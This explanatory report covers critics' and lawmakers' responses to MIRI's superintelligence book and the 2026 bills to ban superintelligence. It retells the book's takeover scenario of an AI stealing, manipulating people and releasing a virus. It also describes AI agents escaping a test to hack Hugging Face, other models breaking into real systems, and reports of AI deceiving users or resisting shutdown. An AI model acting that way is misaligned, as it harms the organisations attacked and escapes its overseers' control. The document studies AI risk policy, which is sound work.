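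Sable has only sixteen hours to save itself, so it hides instructions in the version its makers will release to the public. It steals cryptocurrency, recruits people who think it is their boyfriend and releases a virus that gives its victims cancer. Desperate for cures, governments and companies give AI more computing power and more control of the economy. Alexander preferred the duller account in *AI 2027*, where companies hand over the economy because that is profitable. He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares were still answering critics from 2005 who insisted nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet.

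Mowshowitz agreed that real companies would probably put AI in charge without it needing a virus. He thought the authors had made Sable's task harder on purpose, to convince readers who expect more resistance. He also rejected the complaint that the plot requires a series of unlikely events to all happen, because Sable tries many approaches at once and prepares for some to fail.

Alexander's and Mowshowitz's points are compatible. A system with many possible routes to power is more likely to find one than any single story suggests, but readers judge the story they are given, and each strange event gives them another reason to stop believing it. The gradual version also has different implications for policy, because Sable's makers are in trouble after one night, while people have many opportunities to refuse if companies hand over control bit by bit.

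Alexander thought that many readers would resist for another reason, however good the story was. They have heard other warnings that would change everything if true, about falling sperm counts, dying insects or collapsing birth rates. They can't investigate every warning, so they wait for firmer evidence. This habit often serves people well. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and taking that fear even more seriously would have done far more harm. But the same habit left the United States unprepared when COVID arrived from China.

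He wished the authors had explained why AI deserves an exception. He thought the world spends too little on preventing catastrophes in general, and that people need to act before superintelligence exists because they couldn't control it afterwards. He admitted this wasn't a decisive answer. His criticism does identify a gap in the book, since a reader could find each premise plausible and still treat the conclusion like the other alarming predictions they have learned to ignore.

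### What the critics would do instead

Alexander wants to keep AI companies honest and transparent, help relatively responsible ones such as Anthropic stay competitive, and fund research into how AI systems form goals. Governments could decide what else to do once the danger was closer and easier to understand. He thought MIRI's proposed ban made sense if one accepted its assumptions, because it largely followed standard methods of nuclear arms control. But he thought it focused too much on how inspectors would count chips and too little on how the major powers would come to agree.

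MacAskill favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many technical and political measures that each reduce the risk a little. He thinks a long international ban is extremely unlikely and could do harm. If it stopped only the leading developers, others could catch up, and there would be more competitors when development resumed. MIRI's draft treaty tries to avoid this by limiting everyone's training, though the problem would return if some countries didn't join and the members failed to stop them.

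He was even unsure whether to slow AI down in 2025. He leaned slightly towards speeding it up, because he expected a rapid burst of progress once AI could do AI research. If that burst began sooner, developers would have fewer chips to drive it, and governments would notice the danger earlier. But he wanted governments to be able to slow development later.

A commenter told Collier and Harms that Redwood Research's plan was to keep developing AI until it made AI research thirty times faster, then stop increasing its abilities until researchers had solved alignment. The commenter warned that the plan might have changed. Such a plan differs from MIRI's mainly in when the halt would begin. Governments might still have to monitor chips and enforce the rules, but much more powerful AI would already exist.

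The critics also disagreed with MIRI about what a ban would cost. Collier wrote that mainstream safety organisations saw MIRI's limit of eight advanced chips as impossible to implement and likely to "tank the global economy". Harms replied that giving up future gains isn't the same as becoming poorer. A commenter estimated that AI accounted for more than a tenth of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They expected a ban to cause a market crash and perhaps a small recession, which is less severe than Collier's phrase suggests.

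Whether a ban is worth such drawbacks depends on the size of the risk and how much partial measures would reduce it. To illustrate, suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and partial measures could halve it. A perfect ban would then remove a further 10 percentage points. If the risk were 95% and partial measures could reduce it only to 90%, a perfect ban would remove a further 90 points. MacAskill and MIRI can therefore both care about survival and still recommend very different policies.

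Mowshowitz took a middle position. He didn't endorse MIRI's main demand and thought smaller changes could help more than MIRI believed, but he defended MIRI for asking for what it considered necessary. He also reported an objection from the scientist Michael Nielsen that strengthens the case against building superintelligence. Nielsen worries that even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers would be destabilising at best and fatal at worst. If he is right, solving alignment would not be enough, and the incrementalists would also need a plan for what people might do with so much power. MacAskill already includes human coups among the dangers he wants governments to prepare for.

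The two sides also agreed on more than their arguments suggested. After MacAskill's review, Bensinger accused him of more or less asking governments to let superintelligence happen. MacAskill replied that he wanted governments to have more options, including the ability to monitor computing power and slow development. In a later conversation with Shlegeris, Bensinger said that agreement on such points mattered far more to MIRI than whether someone put the risk at 20–50% or much higher. Shlegeris agreed that these weaker claims mattered most for decisions, but said the authors had chosen to emphasise a much stronger claim, which he and MacAskill rejected.

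## How did legislators and national-security figures respond to MIRI?

Several former American national-security officials endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but none mentioned a ban on superintelligence or the draft treaty in their published comments. In Congress, Representative Brad Sherman cited the book repeatedly, and Senator Bernie Sanders met its authors. Sherman proposed research into controlling AI, and Sanders later called for a ban after hearing from MIRI and many other people.

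### The security endorsements

Jon Wolfsthal, Barack Obama's former senior adviser on nuclear security, gave the strongest endorsement. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced it in June 2025 in *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. Wolfsthal called the book a "compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". In a longer version on the book's website, under *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he added that companies would keep pushing towards superintelligence unless governments began taking "collective and effective action". He didn't say that he meant a treaty, though as an arms-control specialist he could well have had one in mind.

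Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, endorsed the book but disagreed with its conclusion. He was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which coordinated the use of AI across the armed forces. He wrote that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. He still thought the book's proposals for "global guardrails" deserved serious consideration. His endorsement surprised people Bourgon knew in Washington.

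MIRI printed Shanahan's doubts when it announced his endorsement, but its December fundraising appeal didn't mention them when it counted "a retired three-star general" among the book's strong endorsers (MIRI, 2025). Suzanne Spaulding, who once ran what is now the US government's main cybersecurity agency, wrote that the issue "demands" attention, with the reservation that readers didn't have to agree with the book's predictions or prescriptions to find it fascinating. A shorter page of praise on the book's website includes the first remark but omits the reservation.

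Other endorsers praised the book in more general terms. Emma Sky, of Yale's Jackson School of Global Affairs, credited the authors with "credibility, clarity and conviction" and described the book as a call for caution. Fiona Hill, a former staff member of the White House National Security Council, called it "a serious book in every respect", and R.P. Eddy, another former staff member, told readers to "demand the guardrails". These comments are consistent with support for MIRI's treaty, but also with support for mandatory safety tests alone.

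The endorsers' expertise is mostly in arms control, counterterrorism, cybersecurity and military technology. Their opinions are useful evidence on whether AI deserves attention as a security threat, but much weaker evidence on whether training would give a superintelligence the wrong goals, which is a technical question. Wolfsthal was well placed to judge whether the proposed treaty could work, but he didn't assess it in his comment.

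### How MIRI found its endorsers

Readers of *New Endorsements* on LessWrong argued about how much the endorsements proved. One objected that MIRI could send the book to any number of famous people and publish only the favourable replies. Someone on MIRI's side answered that it hadn't sent out many copies. Apart from a few people known to be sympathetic, it had chosen people whose support would help, often without knowing their opinions about AI. The same person had expected Shanahan and Spaulding to disagree strongly and decline, and said MIRI had received few negative reactions, although some people who never replied might have disliked the book.

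According to another comment from MIRI's side, Shanahan was one of several open-minded readers who already had views on AI risk. Others in that group found the book compelling but not wholly convincing, and didn't want to say so publicly. Bourgon found that many members of Congress, executive branch officials and their staff also declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private.

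The published list therefore leaves out both critics and private admirers, so it doesn't show how many security officials agree with MIRI. It does show that some people with reputations to protect were willing to endorse a book with a very blunt title. One LessWrong reader said that many AI safety projects had sought endorsements like these and failed, and took MIRI's success as a sign that the subject was becoming more respectable. Another guessed that the book would have received much the same praise in 2021. Personal connections can secure an impressive endorsement without any wider change of opinion. He had given a copy to a childhood friend whose father was a prominent economist, and he thought the friend had then recommended it to Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

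### Briefings and testimony

MIRI doesn't publish a full list of its work, so its contacts with officials are hard to count. Some took place in public or appear in official statements, but for others MIRI is the only source.

| Contact or response | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Soares advised Sherman on a bill | Sherman's office says so |
| Sherman cited the book in a speech and in a statement about his bill | Sherman's office published both |
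| Yudkowsky and Soares briefed Sanders | MIRI reports it, and Sanders released a video of the meeting |
| Sherman held up the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026 | MIRI reports a public event |
| Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in November 2025 | MIRI reports a public event |
| A MIRI researcher spoke on a panel for the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers | MIRI reports an invitation |
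| Members of Congress said the book had influenced them | MIRI reports it without naming them |

Bourgon, Soares and the Technical Governance Team held most of the meetings with policymakers and security professionals. MIRI thought a larger team could do far more. In late 2025 it hired Brian Abeyta, formerly the National Security Council's director for Pakistan (MIRI 2025, December newsletter). Its earlier strategy had aimed only to reach such officials from outside.

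In Canada, Bourgon told the committee responsible for privacy, ethics and access to information about the dangers of a race to build superintelligence. Aaron Scher, lead author of MIRI's November draft agreement, spoke to the UN's scientific advisers about how countries could verify an AI agreement. These invitations show that official bodies wanted to hear from MIRI, but not that anyone accepted its advice, since committees commonly hear from witnesses who disagree with one another.

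By December 2025, various members of Congress had told MIRI that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. They may have meant that it changed their minds about extinction, or only that it explained more clearly a subject they already worried about. They may also have been being polite. Without their names, nobody outside MIRI can compare these remarks with later votes. MIRI itself wrote that it remained to be seen how much would turn into action.

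Some of the outreach was public. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed how the United States and China could work together to stop superintelligence. In spring 2026, MIRI published an article in The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress, urging the US government to lead a global halt. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. MIRI then asked its supporters to contact their representatives and ask them to support an international halt, which went well beyond what Anthropic had endorsed.

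### Brad Sherman and the book's title

The book's influence on legislators is easiest to document in the case of Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat. In a statement titled *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, he wrote that the book's title "summarized" the catastrophic risk from AI, and that he had consulted Soares while developing his bill. He complained that AI companies spent very little on preventing harm, and that almost nobody was working on the worst dangers.

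But Rep. Brad Sherman did not adopt the authors' remedy. He wrote in the same statement that the call for a six-month pause had failed and that no future pause was likely either. He wanted to fund research instead. In a commencement address at the University of California, Los Angeles, in June 2026, he described AI as a big box and said he wanted researchers to build a small box on top of it. According to the text from his office, the small box would monitor AI for self-awareness, ambition, a survival instinct and self-direction, and prevent them.

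Sherman told the graduates that Yudkowsky and Soares expected AI to become self-aware and self-directed and to find humanity annoying. They do expect AI systems to pursue goals of their own, but their argument doesn't require self-awareness or any dislike of people. The difference would matter to anyone building Sherman's small box, because a monitor designed to detect self-awareness could miss a dangerous system that had none.

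He also said that "we may luck out", since the most powerful computers so far didn't seem to mind being unplugged. MIRI is not reassured by the good behaviour of systems that are too weak to overpower humans.

Sherman proposed another measure the same month, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would have declared a non-binding "sense of Congress" that the government should work with frontier AI companies to study how to stop AI from setting its own objectives. It would have let the companies continue their work. MIRI had already welcomed Sherman's plans for legislation as a sign that policymakers were beginning to recognise catastrophic risks, while insisting that international coordination was necessary.

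Sherman's office doesn't say which parts of the bill Soares suggested. Soares may have helped improve a measure he considered inadequate, or he may have seen it as a first step. Either way, the consultation shows that MIRI could contribute to legislation without persuading its sponsor that a halt was possible.

### What Bernie Sanders took from the warnings

By March 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares had joined other researchers to brief Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, on superintelligence. Sanders was willing to be seen taking them seriously and released a nine-minute video of the meeting. A two-minute version spread widely on Twitter. But many of the legislators, officials and staff Bourgon had spoken to before the book came out would not comment publicly on the book.

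According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, Sen. Bernie Sanders thought the crucial question was who would benefit from AI, though he also discussed experts' worst fears, including extinction. His office's *‘Slow this thing down’* reports that he visited Stanford University in February 2026, just after a series of meetings with industry leaders in California, and said Congress and the public were very unprepared for the "tsunami" to come.

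At the end of April he hosted an online forum on the existential threat of AI, with speakers including the Chinese scientists Yi Zeng and Xue Lan. He said there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate, and compared the need for a treaty to Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons. MIRI publicised the forum and quoted him at length.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's specific requests were still modest in May. Before talks between Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, he asked them to let leading scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines" for dangerous behaviour, according to his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. On 3 September he announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician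 to call for an outright ban.

He came to support MIRI's central demand within several months of meeting its authors. The timing fits the idea that they changed his mind, but the meeting could also have confirmed what he already believed or mattered less than what came later. He had heard from other researchers at the same briefing and from many people afterwards, and AI systems had caused serious incidents over the summer.

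Sanders organised a private briefing for senators on 16 September, exactly a year after the book's publication, but neither Yudkowsky nor Soares was a main speaker. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, names Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Sanders could have chosen these speakers even if MIRI had convinced him, since a famous scientist and an investigator with fresh evidence might be more likely to persuade sceptical colleagues.

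### Alarm in Congress beyond MIRI's contacts

Far more legislators discussed the danger than are known to have met MIRI. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, 40 serving members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level general AI or the loss of control over AI, compared with a handful in early 2023. The increase began long before the book came out, so MIRI can't claim credit for all of it. The members who discussed the subject were also not necessarily worried about it.

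Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* links the surge of concern in September 2026 to the warning Jacob Coxon gave when he left Anthropic. Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, said it was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". If he was right, MIRI's many conversations in Washington had reached only a minority of legislators. His remark is only an impression, but MIRI's leaders gave a similar account that autumn, when they endorsed a statement by Scher that the danger had become known in the policy world "only recently", although MIRI had been warning of it for more than two decades.

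### The race with China

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, took the opposing position in January 2026, when he opened a hearing titled "Winning the AI Arms Race against the Chinese Communist Party" by saying that victory was essential to America's military and economic security. He argued that this race is unusual because AI helps to improve other AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). Trump shared some of this concern, warning that burdensome regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead, though he supported "kill switches" for AI.

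MIRI answers that this is a "suicide race", in which the people of both countries die whoever wins. Mast's point about AI improving AI fits this argument as well as his own. Rapid improvement would help the leading country if it could control the results, but it would also leave less time to discover that control had failed.

The disagreement depends on how likely everyone is to die if somebody builds a superintelligence. Assuming the risk is the same whichever country builds it, winning the race is better than losing only if people survive. If the chance of extinction is 99%, the expected advantage of winning is a hundredth of what it would be with no danger. If it is 10%, nine-tenths of the advantage remains, and an official who expected China to go ahead regardless might still choose to race. Stopping alone wouldn't remove the danger, because China could build the system instead.

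An agreement that stopped both countries would remove the danger as long as it held, and it could be worthwhile even if the chance of extinction were only 10%. The case for a mutual halt therefore does not require near-certainty about extinction, unlike the claim that winning and losing the race would lead to the same outcome. Shanahan's endorsement is an example, since he rejected the forecast of extinction but still wanted governments to consider global safeguards.

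Some legislators reached a similar conclusion without crediting MIRI. At an assembly in Washington in September 2026, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that "no one can win the AI arms race" and called for an end to it. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, organised the event. It is unclear whether Casar got the argument from the institute, MIRI or someone else.

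That spring, MIRI's Bourgon was due to debate Dean Ball, a critic of a ban who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. They were to discuss whether governments should ban superintelligence, at Yale's Buckley Institute. A travel delay kept Ball away, so the organisers turned the event into an interview.

### MIRI's memo on China

MIRI first issued *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) in April, as a memo for American officials who accept the case for a mutual halt but would still want to know whether China might agree to one. MIRI added Xi's latest warning in a July revision and updated the memo again on 13 October.

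In the October version, MIRI quotes Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, where he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had warned in Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition" between countries. China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". This ability resembles the off-switch MIRI proposed in 2024.

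Some of the scientists MIRI quotes are more explicit. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Andrew Yao, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. In September 2026, China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity discussed industry reports of AI systems resisting shutdown. Those reports are hard to reconcile with Sherman's hope that powerful computers don't mind being unplugged.

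The statements MIRI collected are good evidence that China's leaders want to appear willing to cooperate, and that concern about losing control of AI has reached the top of the government. They are weaker evidence that the leaders would stop developing it. MIRI collected them to show a desire to coordinate, so a reader would need other sources to learn what China was doing to catch up with American companies. Most of the officials quoted ask for rules and human control, which a government could support while developing AI as fast as possible.

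Soares nevertheless told Exame in August 2026 that Xi's speech and Sanders's call for a pause were among the encouraging signs. He thought an agreement between the United States and China alone would be enough to stop any company or other country, and that such agreements often come quickly in a crisis. Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but that agreement required no inspections. MIRI's proposed agreement would put foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, and none of the Chinese officials quoted in the memo offered to allow that.

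## How did a ban become proposed law, and how much was MIRI's doing?

In September 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. MIRI had asked for such a ban a year earlier and had briefed one of the American sponsors, but ControlAI, another campaign group, wrote the British bill and advised on the American one. The American sponsors, however, mostly said they were acting because AI systems at several companies had broken into other organisations' computers over the summer.

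### The Statement on Superintelligence and ControlAI's draft

In October 2025, a month after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence. The institute, an American nonprofit, had also organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. The new statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely, and strong public support for building it.

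The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* names signatories from both sides of American politics, including Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Such different people could sign the statement more easily than they could support MIRI's treaty, because they did not have to accept that extinction was almost certain, or agree to limits on chips and the possible use of force.

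On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's call for a prohibition and part of the 2023 letter among the reasons for the bill. Sanders proposed a ban himself more than five months later.

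ControlAI acted more directly by drafting a bill. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, says it shared the draft with congressional offices of both parties over several months. The bill would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue for defence and economic competitiveness. MIRI's treaty would also stop frontier development.

### The incidents and the calls to slow down

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that it had been hacked. The attackers turned out to be AI agents at OpenAI that had escaped from a closed test of their hacking abilities. According to the newsletter Narativ, OpenAI took at least a week to work out that its own product was responsible. The technology news site MeriTalk reported that the agents had also accessed four other publicly available services.

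Sanders's office later wrote that more than 1,000 agents had coordinated to break OpenAI's restrictions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations. Human error played a larger part in these cases. Anthropic's models reached the internet because the company and its testing partner misunderstood each other, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Meta had misconfigured a test. The models still broke into real systems once they were online.

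Most lawmakers who responded wanted something milder than a ban. In July, Republicans and Democrats sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems. In September, ten House members from both parties, also citing the incidents, asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills already before Congress, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports.

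People inside the industry were also calling for restraint. More than a thousand AI company employees supported a possible slowdown in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Jacob Coxon attracted still more attention when he resigned from Anthropic and gave a warning. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him.

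Miotti objected that slowing down would "do nothing" about the threat of extinction. This overstates the case if alignment researchers could use the extra time well. But slowing down would still let companies continue towards superintelligence, which both ControlAI and MIRI want governments to forbid.

### What the sponsors announced and what they filed

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they called it "forthcoming legislation". Some outlets, including MeriTalk, reported that Sanders had introduced it that day, which is why sources give two dates.

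Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the bill on 23 September, before it had a number.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September, between the American announcement and the filing. *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, published by the Turkish site Mynet, reported that he called it the first bill in any G7 parliament that aimed to ban superintelligence. On 7 September, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had told a small audience in Westminster, including some MPs, that AI could well cause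 a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that this was the best case if development continued without regulation.

### What the bills would prohibit

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they filed the bill. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This might have covered AI only as capable as a person. By 23 September, the definition required an AI to exceed human performance across most domains, according to their second press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also covered any AI capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

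Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state. An AI would count if it could seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. It would not have to outperform people in most fields, so a system that was exceptionally good at hacking could qualify even if it was poor at everything else.

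| | MIRI's November 2025 draft | American bill | British bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence** | AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | AI that exceeds people in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by overcoming human authorities |
| **Other advanced AI** | No training above 10²⁴ operations without an exemption | A pause for systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, then government approval | Monitoring and restriction of "precursors" |
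| **Other countries** | An agreement with inspections, sanctions and force as a last resort | International agreements, work with allies and export controls | An international agreement to prohibit superintelligence |

The American threshold for the pause is ten times MIRI's training limit. A developer could train another DeepSeek-R1 without triggering the pause, though MIRI's draft would prohibit it. GPT-4 is above both thresholds. The proposed secretary of AI would adjust the American figure every year. The adjustment matters because, at the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, in about two years developers would need only 10²⁴ operations to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ today.

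During the pause, developers could not train, modify or newly release the covered systems. On this point the American bill is stricter than MIRI's draft, which permits limited further training on existing models. But the American pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Companies could then develop larger models with the department's approval. MIRI would keep its limits until researchers knew how to align a superintelligence.

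Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence itself permanently, so Congress would have to pass another law to allow it. By contrast, MIRI's ban and the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence both have conditions for ending.

The American bill also covers AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill might already cover some existing systems, because researchers have found AI that deceives its users. The British bill defines precursors as the resources and inputs that developers could use to build a superintelligence. This is closer to MIRI's approach, since computer chips are the most obvious such input.

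According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations of the proposed American law. Others could receive a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, along with the intellectual property and other assets involved in the offence. Sanders and Casar also promised a "corporate death penalty", which would let the government force a company to dissolve.

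The sponsors' summary of the bill includes no limits on publishing AI research or designing better chips, both of which MIRI would restrict. The bill's international clause is also much less detailed than MIRI's treaty. The new department would have to work with the State Department towards agreements with other countries, but negotiators would be left to decide who inspects what.

Several current AI company employees endorsed the American bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the "most likely outcome" of the present course was an existential catastrophe (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

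### How the two governments responded

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), published on 15 September. The government also rejected a proposal for a legal power to switch off an AI model in an emergency. On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government still couldn't agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

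Donald Trump was more hostile. He told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States would "encourage" superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He said that whoever won the race would win everything, and repeated his opposition to global control of AI. Vice President JD Vance followed this line less closely. According to Miotti, he told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

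Trump also ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He later held talks with Xi Jinping, and on 25 September the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Reuters reported that China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither name is evidence that the governments had agreed to discuss a ban on superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

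On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Casar had rejected voluntary commitments a week earlier, saying that no other industry works that way.

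The incident channel is the closest either government came to taking a step in MIRI's *Summary*, which proposes setting up direct lines between senior American and Chinese officials before any limits on training. But governments set up similar lines during the Cold War, so American officials did not need MIRI to suggest one.

### After the November elections

Sanders wanted his allies to campaign on the ban. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said in Wu (2026), *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. He and Casar said the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if they retook Congress in the midterms. Democrats won both chambers, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had helped introduce the bill, then called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence from "day 1".

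Landes counts about 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the election, of which voters passed about 33 that restricted them. These voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and pressure on local services rather than superintelligence.

Both versions of the American bill remained in committee. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again. In a December speech, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and said he would revive the bill when the new Congress met in January, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports. Even with Democratic majorities, the bill would need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

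Sobel's bill had little chance for a different reason. It is a private member's bill, one introduced by an MP outside the government, and few of these become law. Its second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged the bill unlikely to progress much further without government support.

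### Who influenced the sponsors?

MIRI's best-documented contact with a sponsor is the briefing that Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers gave Sanders by March 2026. The bills came months later, and briefing Sanders on the danger doesn't show that MIRI helped write them. ControlAI's role is much clearer, since it wrote Sobel's bill and advised on the American one. The Future of Life Institute hosted Sanders and Casar at its assembly on 15 September, but that was twelve days after they announced their bill.

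Some critics have exaggerated ControlAI's part. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) repeats a claim that ControlAI drafted the American bill, but the news report it quotes as evidence says only that ControlAI "consulted" on it. Miotti also says ControlAI's own draft would leave other AI development alone, whereas Sanders and Casar would pause the most advanced systems.

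RedState emphasizes ControlAI's support from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who attends its board meetings as an observer. The connection is relevant, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was behind the bill, which would halt the company's most valuable work.

The American bill's wording is a little more evidence that MIRI influenced it. Sanders and Casar's first summary covered AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", and the Los Angeles Times reports that the filed version added humanity's "destruction". MIRI's November 2025 draft covers AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Someone who worked on the bill may have read MIRI's draft. But only a few words match, "plan and execute" is a common phrase, and the wording could have come from ControlAI or another adviser.

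The bill also shares features with the one ControlAI wrote for Sobel. Both restrict "precursors", though they use the word differently, and both treat power over a government as a mark of superintelligence. The clearest textual evidence of influence is for the Future of Life Institute, because Sanders's data-centre bill quotes its statement. The quotation shows that the institute influenced his thinking in March, but not that it influenced the details of the ban he proposed in September.

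Sanders and Casar gave most of the credit to events. Sanders called the Hugging Face attack "a wake-up call" for Congress. Casar said in a television interview, transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, that there was news "almost every few days" of models escaping human control or defying orders, while Congress and the president had done essentially nothing. In their first press release, they also held AI companies to their promises to stop if they couldn't continue safely. Neither of their September press releases mentions MIRI or its book.

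Politicians choose reasons they expect to persuade the public, so these statements don't rule out other influences. A recent attack on a well-known company is easier to explain than a book about a future danger. But a member of Congress could cite the book when introducing a bill, as Brad Sherman did, and Sanders and Casar didn't.

Sanders's reasoning also differs from MIRI's. He adopted its central demand without sharing its near-certainty of disaster. In December he said that the experts' fears might be misplaced and AI might turn out well, but that Congress should act on their warnings anyway. He also objected to the power of "AI oligarchs", and in June had proposed taxing the largest AI companies' stock to create a public wealth fund. He could have favoured strict controls on these companies even if he had never met Yudkowsky or Soares.

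Sanders and Casar announced their bill before Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay, so neither event can have prompted it, though both made it more newsworthy by the time Sanders and Casar filed it. The Hugging Face announcement came seven weeks before theirs. By then the book had been out for almost a year, and MIRI had been warning of superintelligence for about two decades. The incidents are therefore the best explanation of why the bills appeared when they did.

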